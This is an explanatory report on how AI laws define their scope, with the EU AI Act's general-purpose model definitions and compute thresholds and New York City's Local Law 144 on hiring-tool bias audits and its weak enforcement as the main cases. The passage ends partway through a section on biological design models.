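# The Scope of AI Regulation: How Laws Cover General-Purpose AI and What Narrow Definitions Miss

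## What the scope of an AI rule is, and how to tell whether a gap in it matters

AI regulation is the body of law that places duties on the people and companies who build, supply or use artificial intelligence. The scope of a rule is the set of systems, uses, actors and stages of development it covers. Lawmakers found scope fairly easy to define when each AI product had one purpose, such as scoring loan applications or reading number plates. General-purpose AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no single purpose. The same model can draft contracts and tutor children, and other companies build it into products that its developer never sees.

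An employer might receive 200 applications for one post, and a manager might paste the CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the ten best candidates, in order. If the chatbot ranks older applicants lower for no good reason, whether anyone has broken a rule, and who, depends on what the rule applies to.

A rule about the model, the trained network underneath the chatbot, binds the developer. It covers this hiring round and every other use, whatever the manager types. Because it covers every use, it can contain very little about hiring. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that the many uses of a general-purpose model share only technical properties, such as size and computing power, so rules aimed at the model are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

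A rule about the product applies to whoever sells the chatbot, and much then depends on what the seller said the chatbot was for. A rule about the use, here recruitment, applies mainly to the employer and may not cover the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. Such laws would cover the company behind the chatbot, but not the employer or a small software company whose hiring tool is just as biased.

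A rule that prohibits a harm doesn't need to define AI. A ban on age discrimination in hiring applies to the employer whether the bias came from a chatbot, a spreadsheet or the manager's own prejudice. But enforcement comes only after the discrimination has happened, and a rejected applicant who never learns that a chatbot ranked the candidates has little evidence to bring to court.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

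Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which combines a list of sensitive uses with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The basic distinction is between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which adds whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. The distinction matters to lawyers because duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can reach the businesses that build on the model or use it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which compares places that host no leading AI developer.

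The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions in full. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, is a product that is built on such a model and itself serves many purposes. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, free or for payment. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. So the chatbot company is a provider, the employer is a deployer, and a jobseeker who uses the chatbot to polish a CV at home is neither.

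Two more terms determine when duties begin. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. The second definition covers only systems, which matters for a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own staff.

The most troublesome term is "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, and recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw fine distinctions between similar tools based on their purpose. Their worked examples on employment treat a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk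 even where recruiters can override it. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, and neither is one that only schedules interviews, although the same general-purpose model could power all three.

A general chatbot has no such clear purpose. The European Commission proposes to determine its intended purpose from the provider's own documents. If they present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing contradicts it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and calls it a potentially high bar, since many providers promote their products for human resources and recruitment.

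Under the Act, an employer can also take on a provider's duties, because these fall on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, warns that using a general-purpose tool to sift CVs can have this effect. On these two readings, who bears the heaviest duties depends on the chatbot company's paperwork. If the company clearly excluded hiring, a manager who uses the chatbot for hiring anyway may turn the employer into a provider. If it did not, the chatbot was high-risk from the start and the heaviest duties fall on the company. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the duties for listed uses such as recruitment do not apply until December 2027.

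### Measuring a model by the computation that trained it

Some rules avoid purpose altogether and sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For today's language models a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

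Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts.

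PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is just below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission's *General FAQ* gives as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Another model in the same guidance has only 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It is about a quarter of the size and used nearly nine times the compute, so a size threshold could include only the first model, while a compute threshold could include only the second.

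### Five ways to bring a model into scope

Schwab and colleagues sort legal definitions of general-purpose AI into five categories, based on how each definition brings systems into scope. The categories also work well for AI rules in general.

- Written description: the rule covers any system that fits the words. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, with its "wide range of distinct tasks", works this way.
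- Capability threshold: the rule covers a model once some number passes a line. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, draws its line at 10²⁶ training operations. The label is a little generous, because compute measures what went into a model rather than what it can do.
- Context of use: the same model moves in or out of scope depending on where someone puts it to work. Ranking job applicants is in, and proofreading the staff newsletter is out.
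- Designation: a public authority names the model. The EU and South Korea both have this power alongside their numerical thresholds.
- Type of output: the kind of content decides. A duty to label AI-generated video covers any tool that makes video, however limited, and does not touch a chatbot that ranks applicants in text.

A single law can use several of these, and the choice affects when a developer can know whether the law applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points out that facts about a model become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Test results are available only once the model exists, and its effects on the public appear only after release. A developer who learns only after release that it had a duty to take care over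 training data can do little to meet that duty.

They also ask whether outsiders can check the figure. Data centre operators may be able to verify compute, but the size of a training dataset can be entirely invisible from outside. Designation also depends on information, since an authority can only name a model it knows enough about.

### Four questions to ask about a gap

A coverage gap is a harm or activity that lawmakers meant a rule to address, or that it plausibly should address, and that it does not reach. Gaps are easy to find, because every scope leaves something out. Four questions help to pick out the ones that matter:

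1. Does other law reach the harm?
2. Did lawmakers exclude the matter deliberately, and for a reason?
3. Does the gap follow from the form of the rule, so that it will recur?
4. Did the gap stop an authority from learning of the harm or acting on it?

In the hiring example, discrimination law probably covers the employer even if no AI statute does, so the gap in the AI statute matters less than it seems to. Bommasani and colleagues think that existing authorities could deal with many AI harms, and that reviewing their powers would show where new ones are needed. Such a review has to be detailed enough to check what triggers each existing duty. Schwab and colleagues found that several countries send AI incident reports through channels that earlier laws set up for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. These channels keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that leaks no personal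 data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however severe the results. Regulators can avoid this problem, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority does by instructing firms to file a report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

Some exclusions are plainly intentional. The EU AI Act leaves out systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and other countries have comparable exclusions. Anyone who objects to such an exclusion is objecting to a policy and has to address the reasons behind it. In a smaller example, India's guidelines attach no penalty to reports in a planned national database of AI incidents, because the government wants companies to report failures without fear. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that treated a missing penalty as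 a design choice, so a rule's silence is weak evidence of a deliberate decision.

The form of a rule shows whether a gap in it is a drafting slip or systematic. If a list of covered jobs leaves out apprentices by mistake, one amendment fixes the gap. A systematic gap recurs in new cases because the rule depends on something that does not correspond to the harm. Wang and colleagues describe how EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and obtained commercially useful altered crops outside the rules, with risks that may be at least as great as those of recombinant DNA. A rule that depends on a product's stated purpose has a similar weakness, because it will be hard to apply to any product whose seller states no purpose or every purpose.

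Other gaps matter little, because the authority learns of the harm anyway and has another power it can use. The serious gaps keep the authority from learning of the harm. Suppose 500 employers use the same chatbot, and it marks older applicants down slightly each time. No single employer would notice a pattern. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one actor to report on what it controls, and that no body is responsible for combining the reports. Under those duties, nobody is responsible for detecting a harm that shows only in the aggregate.

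The answers do not add up to a score. An exclusion that leaves an authority unable to see serious harm needs very good reasons, even if it was deliberate and carefully argued.

### Gaps in scope and failures to enforce

An authority that does nothing about a harm may lack the legal power to act, or it may have the power and not use it. Only the lack of power is a gap in scope. A rough check is to ask whether the rule as written would let a well-staffed and willing regulator act. If it would, the failure is one of enforcement, and a wider definition would only add more unenforced duties.

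Reporting duties show the difference between a gap in scope and a gap in enforcement. A law has a gap in scope if it does not define which incidents a company must report, or defines them too narrowly, because the company may then not have to report anything when something goes wrong. If the law defines the incidents but sets no penalty for failing to report them, the duty exists but the authority has no means to enforce it.

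The two kinds of failure can also occur together. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from earlier AI policy in New York that widespread "null compliance" is likely where a company alone determines whether a rule covers it. The company publishes nothing, and an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the rule or correctly judged that the rule did not apply. Enforcement is then weak because of how lawmakers defined the scope. More inspectors would help only if they could demand the facts behind the company's judgement.

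### When narrow scope is the better choice

A gap in a rule does not always justify broadening it. Bommasani and colleagues start from proportionality, the principle that a duty should match the risk and that those who owe it should have the means to comply. Ordinary law often applies this principle. In the United States, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below a coverage threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act and are exempt from its record-keeping duties. Similarly, a three-person firm that asks a chatbot to sort ten CVs cannot commission the kind of audit a bank could.

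A broad rule can also make the information it collects less useful. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a system for reporting harmful AI incidents begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because over-inclusive criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the general-purpose model is usually the wrong target for regulation. Ranking applicants, writing a bedtime story and drafting a legal brief raise different risks, and each already has its own law and experts. A compute threshold aimed at dangerous models could sweep in harmless climate modelling and miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation. They add that a developer cannot foresee most of what customers will do, and that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. They would allow technical thresholds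 only where rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

This argument is persuasive for hiring, but less so for dangers that a model carries into every use. Schwab and colleagues observe that a capability such as meaningful help with biological weapons arises when a developer trains the model, passes to every system built on it, and is not visible from any single application. Regulators would have trouble finding it under a rule that covers only listed uses. Wang and colleagues' conditions leave room for such cases, so the two groups differ less on principle than on how much of AI's risk is of this kind.

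A narrow rule is easier to defend when somebody can widen it later. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and may add new ones, subject to conditions. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to allow for changes to both the threshold and the metric it applies to, because a metric that identifies risky models today may stop doing so as developers change how they build models.

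## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

An employer in New York City who asks a chatbot to rank job applicants may be breaking a law written for hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate "automated employment decision tools". When enforcement began in July 2023, New York became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers one use of AI and places its duties on employers and employment agencies, which in practice must also work out whether it applies to them.

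An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the company that built the tool has no duty to arrange an audit. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

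The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants who were selected, and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". In an example from the city's implementing rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under a US convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

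The auditor must calculate these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not for age, so a chatbot that marks down older applicants could pass the audit.

### Which tools the law covers

The statute covers computational processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It applies only if the employer also uses the process to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Almost any modern recruitment software could meet the first condition, so the law's reach depends mainly on the word "substantially".

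The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, had to say what that word meant. Its rule limits the phrase to three cases. The employer must do one of the following:

1. rely solely on the tool's "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, and consider nothing else;
2. use that output as one of several criteria, and give it more weight than any other;
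3. use it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a human decision.

The Department rewrote the rule twice after public comment. The final version widened the list of techniques that count as AI but kept what the law firm Proskauer calls the "narrow definition" of substantial assistance, so it covers many kinds of software, but only for a few uses.

A retailer that uses a product to score applicants from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects everyone below 60 falls under the first case. This is true even if a manager later interviews the remaining applicants and picks one, because the law treats screening as an employment decision. But the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so the retailer would not need an audit if it used the same product to search a database of CVs for people to invite.

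Suppose a bank buys the same product and combines the score with a work sample and an interview. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the second case applies and the bank needs an audit. If all three count equally, the score does not outweigh any other criterion, so the bank needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule a different conclusion. The software is identical and could be just as biased, and the score could still decide the outcome whenever candidates are close. Many recruiters never assign weights. They glance at the score, read the CV and form an impression, and nobody knows how much the score contributed to it.

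The third tool is a general chatbot that a recruiter asks to summarise CVs. The rule defines a simplified output as a prediction or classification, which may be a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. It excludes tools that merely translate or transcribe existing text. A prose summary fits neither description well, because it leaves out some of the text but need not classify anyone. On the most natural reading, the law does not cover a plain summary, even if the chatbot routinely omits experience that would have got a candidate an interview.

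The answer changes if the recruiter asks for more than a summary. "Strong candidate" at the end of a summary looks like a recommendation, and a list of the ten best candidates is a ranking. A manager who interviews only those ten has relied solely on the ranking, so the law probably applies. The law can therefore cover general-purpose AI, regardless of what the chatbot company says its product is for, which would matter under the EU's AI Act. Compliance would be difficult, because the law would require an independent audit before anyone typed the request, and the request may be different next week. Auditors may use test data where an employer has too little historical data, but someone would still have to keep the prompt and procedure the same for the results to be useful. Other people may also not know that a chatbot was used unless the manager tells them.

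### The search for published audits

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* on an attempt to find out how many employers were complying. They trained 155 Cornell University students to act like diligent jobseekers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

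They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the employers had no vacancies in the city at the time, which might explain why they had no notice, but among the 267 that did have vacancies, the students still found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

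Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied with the law but did not know how many were required to, so they do not conclude that the other 95% were breaking it. An employer with nothing on its website might have used no tool, or might have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" anyone. It might also have been waiting for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and hidden the results. Some of these explanations are lawful and some are not. The researchers introduced the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, and they stress that it describes what the public knows, not a third state between obeying the law and breaking it.

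Businesses often assess for themselves whether a regulation applies to them. A shop decides whether it sells alcohol and needs a licence, for example, but anyone can check by looking at the shelves. Under Local Law 144, the answer depends on how much weight a recruiter gave to an algorithm's score, which an applicant can't observe.

Employers also have reasons to decide that the law does not cover them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for a single continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, though they may all have been right. One employer that published an audit prefaced it with a long disclaimer saying that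 the law did not really cover its tool.

There are also signs that some employers broke the law by not posting audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. These accounts are second-hand and don't show how often this happened, but they are the best evidence of it in the study.

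### The Comptroller's audit

The Office of the New York State Comptroller audited the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. The Department received two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

One reason was that complaints often failed to reach the Department. DLA Piper reports that the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general line for information and complaints, and that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

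The auditors also rechecked the Department's review of 32 companies. The Department had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and public posting. The Department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

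Timko and Schmidt note in a footnote that the Department took the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The Department could notice that an audit was defective without proving that the employer used a covered tool, so the law's definition can hardly explain why the Department missed so much. The review also provides no evidence about the far larger number of employers that had published nothing.

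The Department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because under this law it would see the same lack of evidence whether many employers were breaking the law or many were exempt from it. Its lack of resources was a better argument. Six months earlier, the then-commissioner, Mayuga (2025), had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the task. Mayuga described an "education-first approach".

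The Department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and review bias audits more carefully. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

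The city has since given the agency more people and a more combative leader, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the Council in May that the agency had 409 staff and authority for 561, its highest number ever. He listed many enforcement actions, on matters from delivery workers' pay to a used-car dealer's deceptive practices, but did not mention Local Law 144. By November the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), was listing algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

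The definition has attracted less attention. Hoodline reports that a Council bill in May 2026 proposed an AI watchdog office with an online complaint portal. This might help with the misdirected calls. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect the city's own employees and uses the definition from Local Law 144.

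### Scope or enforcement?

For the 32 companies, the failure was in enforcement. A competent reviewer using the workbook would have found more than one problem without any change to the definition. The misrouted calls were also an enforcement failure.

For employers that disclose nothing, failures of definition and enforcement are harder to separate, because the definition weakens enforcement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection advises people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant would normally learn from the employer's notice. An employer that has decided its tool is out of scope sends no notice, so the applicant doesn't know there is anything to complain about and can't name the tool. An enforcement system that relies on complaints will then receive very few, even if every 311 operator knows where to send them.

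Sources disagree on whether the Department can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed but rarely used. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena authority, though in an account that deals mainly with consumer protection law. If the Comptroller is right, the Department could ask employers that have disclosed nothing what software they use and how. Self-assessment would then be less of an obstacle than it appears to outsiders.

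Such an inquiry would also be the best way to determine how much of the blame lies with enforcement and how much with the law's definition. The Department could pick 100 silent employers at random and require each to show which tools it used and what recruiters did with the output. If most used covered tools without an audit, the main problem would be enforcement. If most used scoring tools but gave the score slightly too little weight for the law to apply, the main problem would be the definition. If most used no such tools, the low numbers in the Cornell study would be much less alarming. Vendors' customer lists would be a cheaper place to start, since they would show how many employers in the city had bought scoring software, though not how they used it.

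Investigators could use an employer's records to check its claims about how much weight it gives a score. Suppose a company says its score is a minor factor, but its recruiters advanced 90% of applicants with high scores and 2% of those with low ones. These figures would not prove that recruiters relied on the score, since good human judgement might have led to the same choices, but they would give an investigator grounds to ask for more evidence.

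The city will soon have a rough test of the law, because a larger agency will be enforcing the same definition. A jump in published audits would suggest that employers had been ignoring the law. If employers instead wrote memos explaining that no score ever outweighs an interview, the definition would look like the bigger problem.

Wright and colleagues propose to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from jobseekers' data, whatever the employer says about its use. This would cover the bank with three equal criteria, and an investigator would only need to establish that the tool existed. The proposal has a drawback, which they partly concede. The present rule may encourage employers to rely less on algorithms, and that incentive would disappear if a score that recruiters barely looked at still required an annual audit. Colorado's legislators tried a wider definition of decision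 tools in 2024 and met strong resistance. The proposal also would not clearly cover the recruiter who asks a chatbot for summaries, because a summary contains no score or ranking.

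## How general-purpose AI came into the EU AI Act, and which models it covers

Unlike New York, which regulated a single use of AI, the European Union set out to regulate a long list of uses in one law. During the negotiations, it added duties for providers of the models behind those uses.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face none. The Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

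### A draft with no place for GPT-3

A company reading the draft would first check whether its software counted as AI. The broad definition covered software that used machine learning, logic-based methods or ordinary statistics to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The company would then compare its product's intended purpose with the list of high-risk uses.

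GPT-3, OpenAI's language model released in June 2020, would have easily met the definition because it used machine learning to produce content. But it had no particular purpose to compare with the list. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) argues that for this reason the draft was already out of date when it was published. The Commission had decided to judge risk by sector and intended use in a February 2020 white paper, and it kept that approach after GPT-3 appeared.

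They trace the approach to the scandals of the late 2010s. COMPAS, a program that estimated how likely US defendants were to reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than comparable white defendants. Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters. Both cases involved software closer to statistics than to autonomous machines, and lawmakers came to think of AI harm as the result of bad data in a known setting. The idea of an intended purpose, borrowed from product-safety law, suited such software well.

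The draft Act suited GPT-3 badly. If a five-person company had built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-3, the tool would have been high-risk and the company would have been its provider, with duties over data quality and risk management. OpenAI, which had chosen the training data and built the model that did the ranking, could have had no duties.

### From early warnings to a chapter on models

The campaign group Future of Life Institute and others raised the problem in a public consultation in August 2021, as Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Slovenia then chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law, and that November it suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. France took over the chair in 2022 and developed the idea. By late 2022 the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should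 have some obligations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with tiered duties for "foundation models", a term for large models that others adapt. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. They dropped foundation models and generative AI as separate categories, kept only "general-purpose AI", and gave general-purpose AI models their own chapter.

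Accounts differ on how much of this was due to ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers realised there was a significant gap only after its release. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute and worked on these provisions, has an interest in showing that the warnings came earlier, but the Slovenian text did come a year before ChatGPT. Lawmakers knew about the gap in 2021 but did not treat it as urgent until ChatGPT became famous, and they added the tiered duties for models after its release.

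The resulting chapter has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier, which covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this tier. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

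### Should the law target models or uses?

In 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, researchers led by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and others published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI from it. The AI Now Institute, the research organisation that released the brief, counted more than 50 signatories. Their main argument was that developers are better placed to address risks because they choose the data and the design, while the businesses that build on a model often lack the money, access and ability to correct its faults. They argued that rules covering only finished products would let developers profit from those products without being held responsible for them. They also warned that a developer might escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

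The brief's claim that risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer" is too strong for hiring. The five-person company could run a few thousand test CVs through its own tool, compare the scores of older and younger applicants, and refuse to sell the tool if the gap was large. But it could not inspect or change GPT-3's training data, and it might not even know when the developer altered the model, so it would need the developer to fix the cause of any bias it found.

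Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach. Besides objecting that rules for models are shallow, they argue that general-purpose models are harder to test. An auditor of a CV-ranking tool knows what the tool is supposed to do and what inputs it will receive, and another auditor can repeat the test. With a general-purpose model, the auditor has to guess how it will be used, and later changes to the prompt or the model can alter the results. They criticise California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 for requiring developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, because that depends so much on what other people do with it.

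Their prediction holds for the Act's lower tier, where none of the four duties requires a developer to find out whether its model ranks job applicants fairly. Yet the duties have some benefits that rules on use could not provide. The five-person company needs documentation that only the developer can write. Copyright disputes can arise from the training itself, before anyone has used the model, so a list of regulated uses would be poorly suited to dealing with them.

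The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues still want developers to bear responsibility, because developers control the core components and are few enough to have great market power. Their exception for severe risks could also cover engineered pandemics. Their preference for rules on use is the better approach to hiring, supported by information from developers. The AI Now signatories have the better case on copyright in training data and on dangerous capabilities.

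The signatories also demanded that the category of general-purpose AI cover a range of technologies, not just chatbots and large language models. This demand attracted less notice. Whether the Act covers that range depends on two definitions and how the Commission interprets them.

### The wording of the two definitions

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model. Taken in order, its phrases work as follows.

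- "Trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale": in self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its own training data, so nobody has to label the examples. The article introduces this phrase with the word "including", so a model trained in another way can still qualify.
- "Displays significant generality": the Act does not define generality. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, offer one clue. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision should count as general.
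- "Capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks": the model needs both quality and range. The article gives no number of tasks and no way to tell when two tasks are distinct. Translating a contract and summarising it might be two tasks or two versions of one.
- "Regardless of the way the model is placed on the market": it makes no difference whether customers download the model, connect to it over the internet or receive it inside an app.
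- "Can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications": the possibility is enough, even if nobody has built anything on the model yet.

The article then makes an exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Article 3(66), on general-purpose AI systems, requires the product itself to "serve a variety of purposes", either directly or as part of other AI systems. A CV-ranking tool built on a general-purpose model doesn't qualify because it serves only one purpose, even though that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. If a model falls outside the definition in Article 3(63), nothing built on it alone can be a general-purpose AI system.

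Neither definition mentions AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions such as calling other software. The European Commission considers the existing wording sufficient, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, with its interface, form a system. An advantage of loose wording is that it can cover agents without naming them. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may have made the wording acceptable to the legislators, and they expect it to need a good deal of interpretation.

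### The line at 10²³ operations

A developer can't easily tell from this wording whether its model is covered. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered a simpler test. The Commission had concluded that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible, so it based the test on how much computation the training took and what kind of output the model produces, both of which a developer would already know.

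A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language as text (including computer code) or audio, or generate images or video from text. That amount of compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, the kind of model described in recital 98.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records that the Commission raised its proposed threshold from 10²² to 10²³. The Commission explains in a footnote that its examples below the higher figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The earlier version would also have created a formal presumption that a model above the threshold was general-purpose, which a developer could rebut, whereas the final test is only "indicative".

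The test can therefore be wrong in exceptional cases. A model that passes it is still outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails it is inside if it is nonetheless general. The Commission illustrates this with models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Does it pass the test? | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
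| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | Not general-purpose if this is all it does well |
| Composes music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | Not general-purpose if this is all it does well |
| Sharpens low-resolution images | Yes, because it generates images | Not general-purpose if this is all it does well |
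| Plays chess or video games | No | Not general-purpose if this is all it does well |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | Not general-purpose if this is all it does well |

The output condition excludes harmless climate models, as the last example shows. This addresses one of Wang and colleagues' objections to compute thresholds, that they would catch such models. The Commission justifies the condition by saying that language lets a model "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other type of output confers such a wide range of abilities.

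The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that falls outside the test has little reason to comply voluntarily.

### Biological design models

The output condition is hardest to apply to models that generate biological sequences, such as proteins and DNA. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, completes partial descriptions of proteins, which may combine the chain of amino acids, the three-dimensional shape and the biological function. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation, can predict the effects of DNA mutations and design new DNA sequences. Such models could speed up work on vaccines and crops, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

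ESM3 and Evo 2 both took a great deal of computation to train. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, puts ESM3-large, the largest version, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, a review, says Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. If each nucleotide counts as one token, the usual formula gives 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate is rough because Evo 2 does not have the standard design of a language model, but it is more than 20 times the Commission's threshold.

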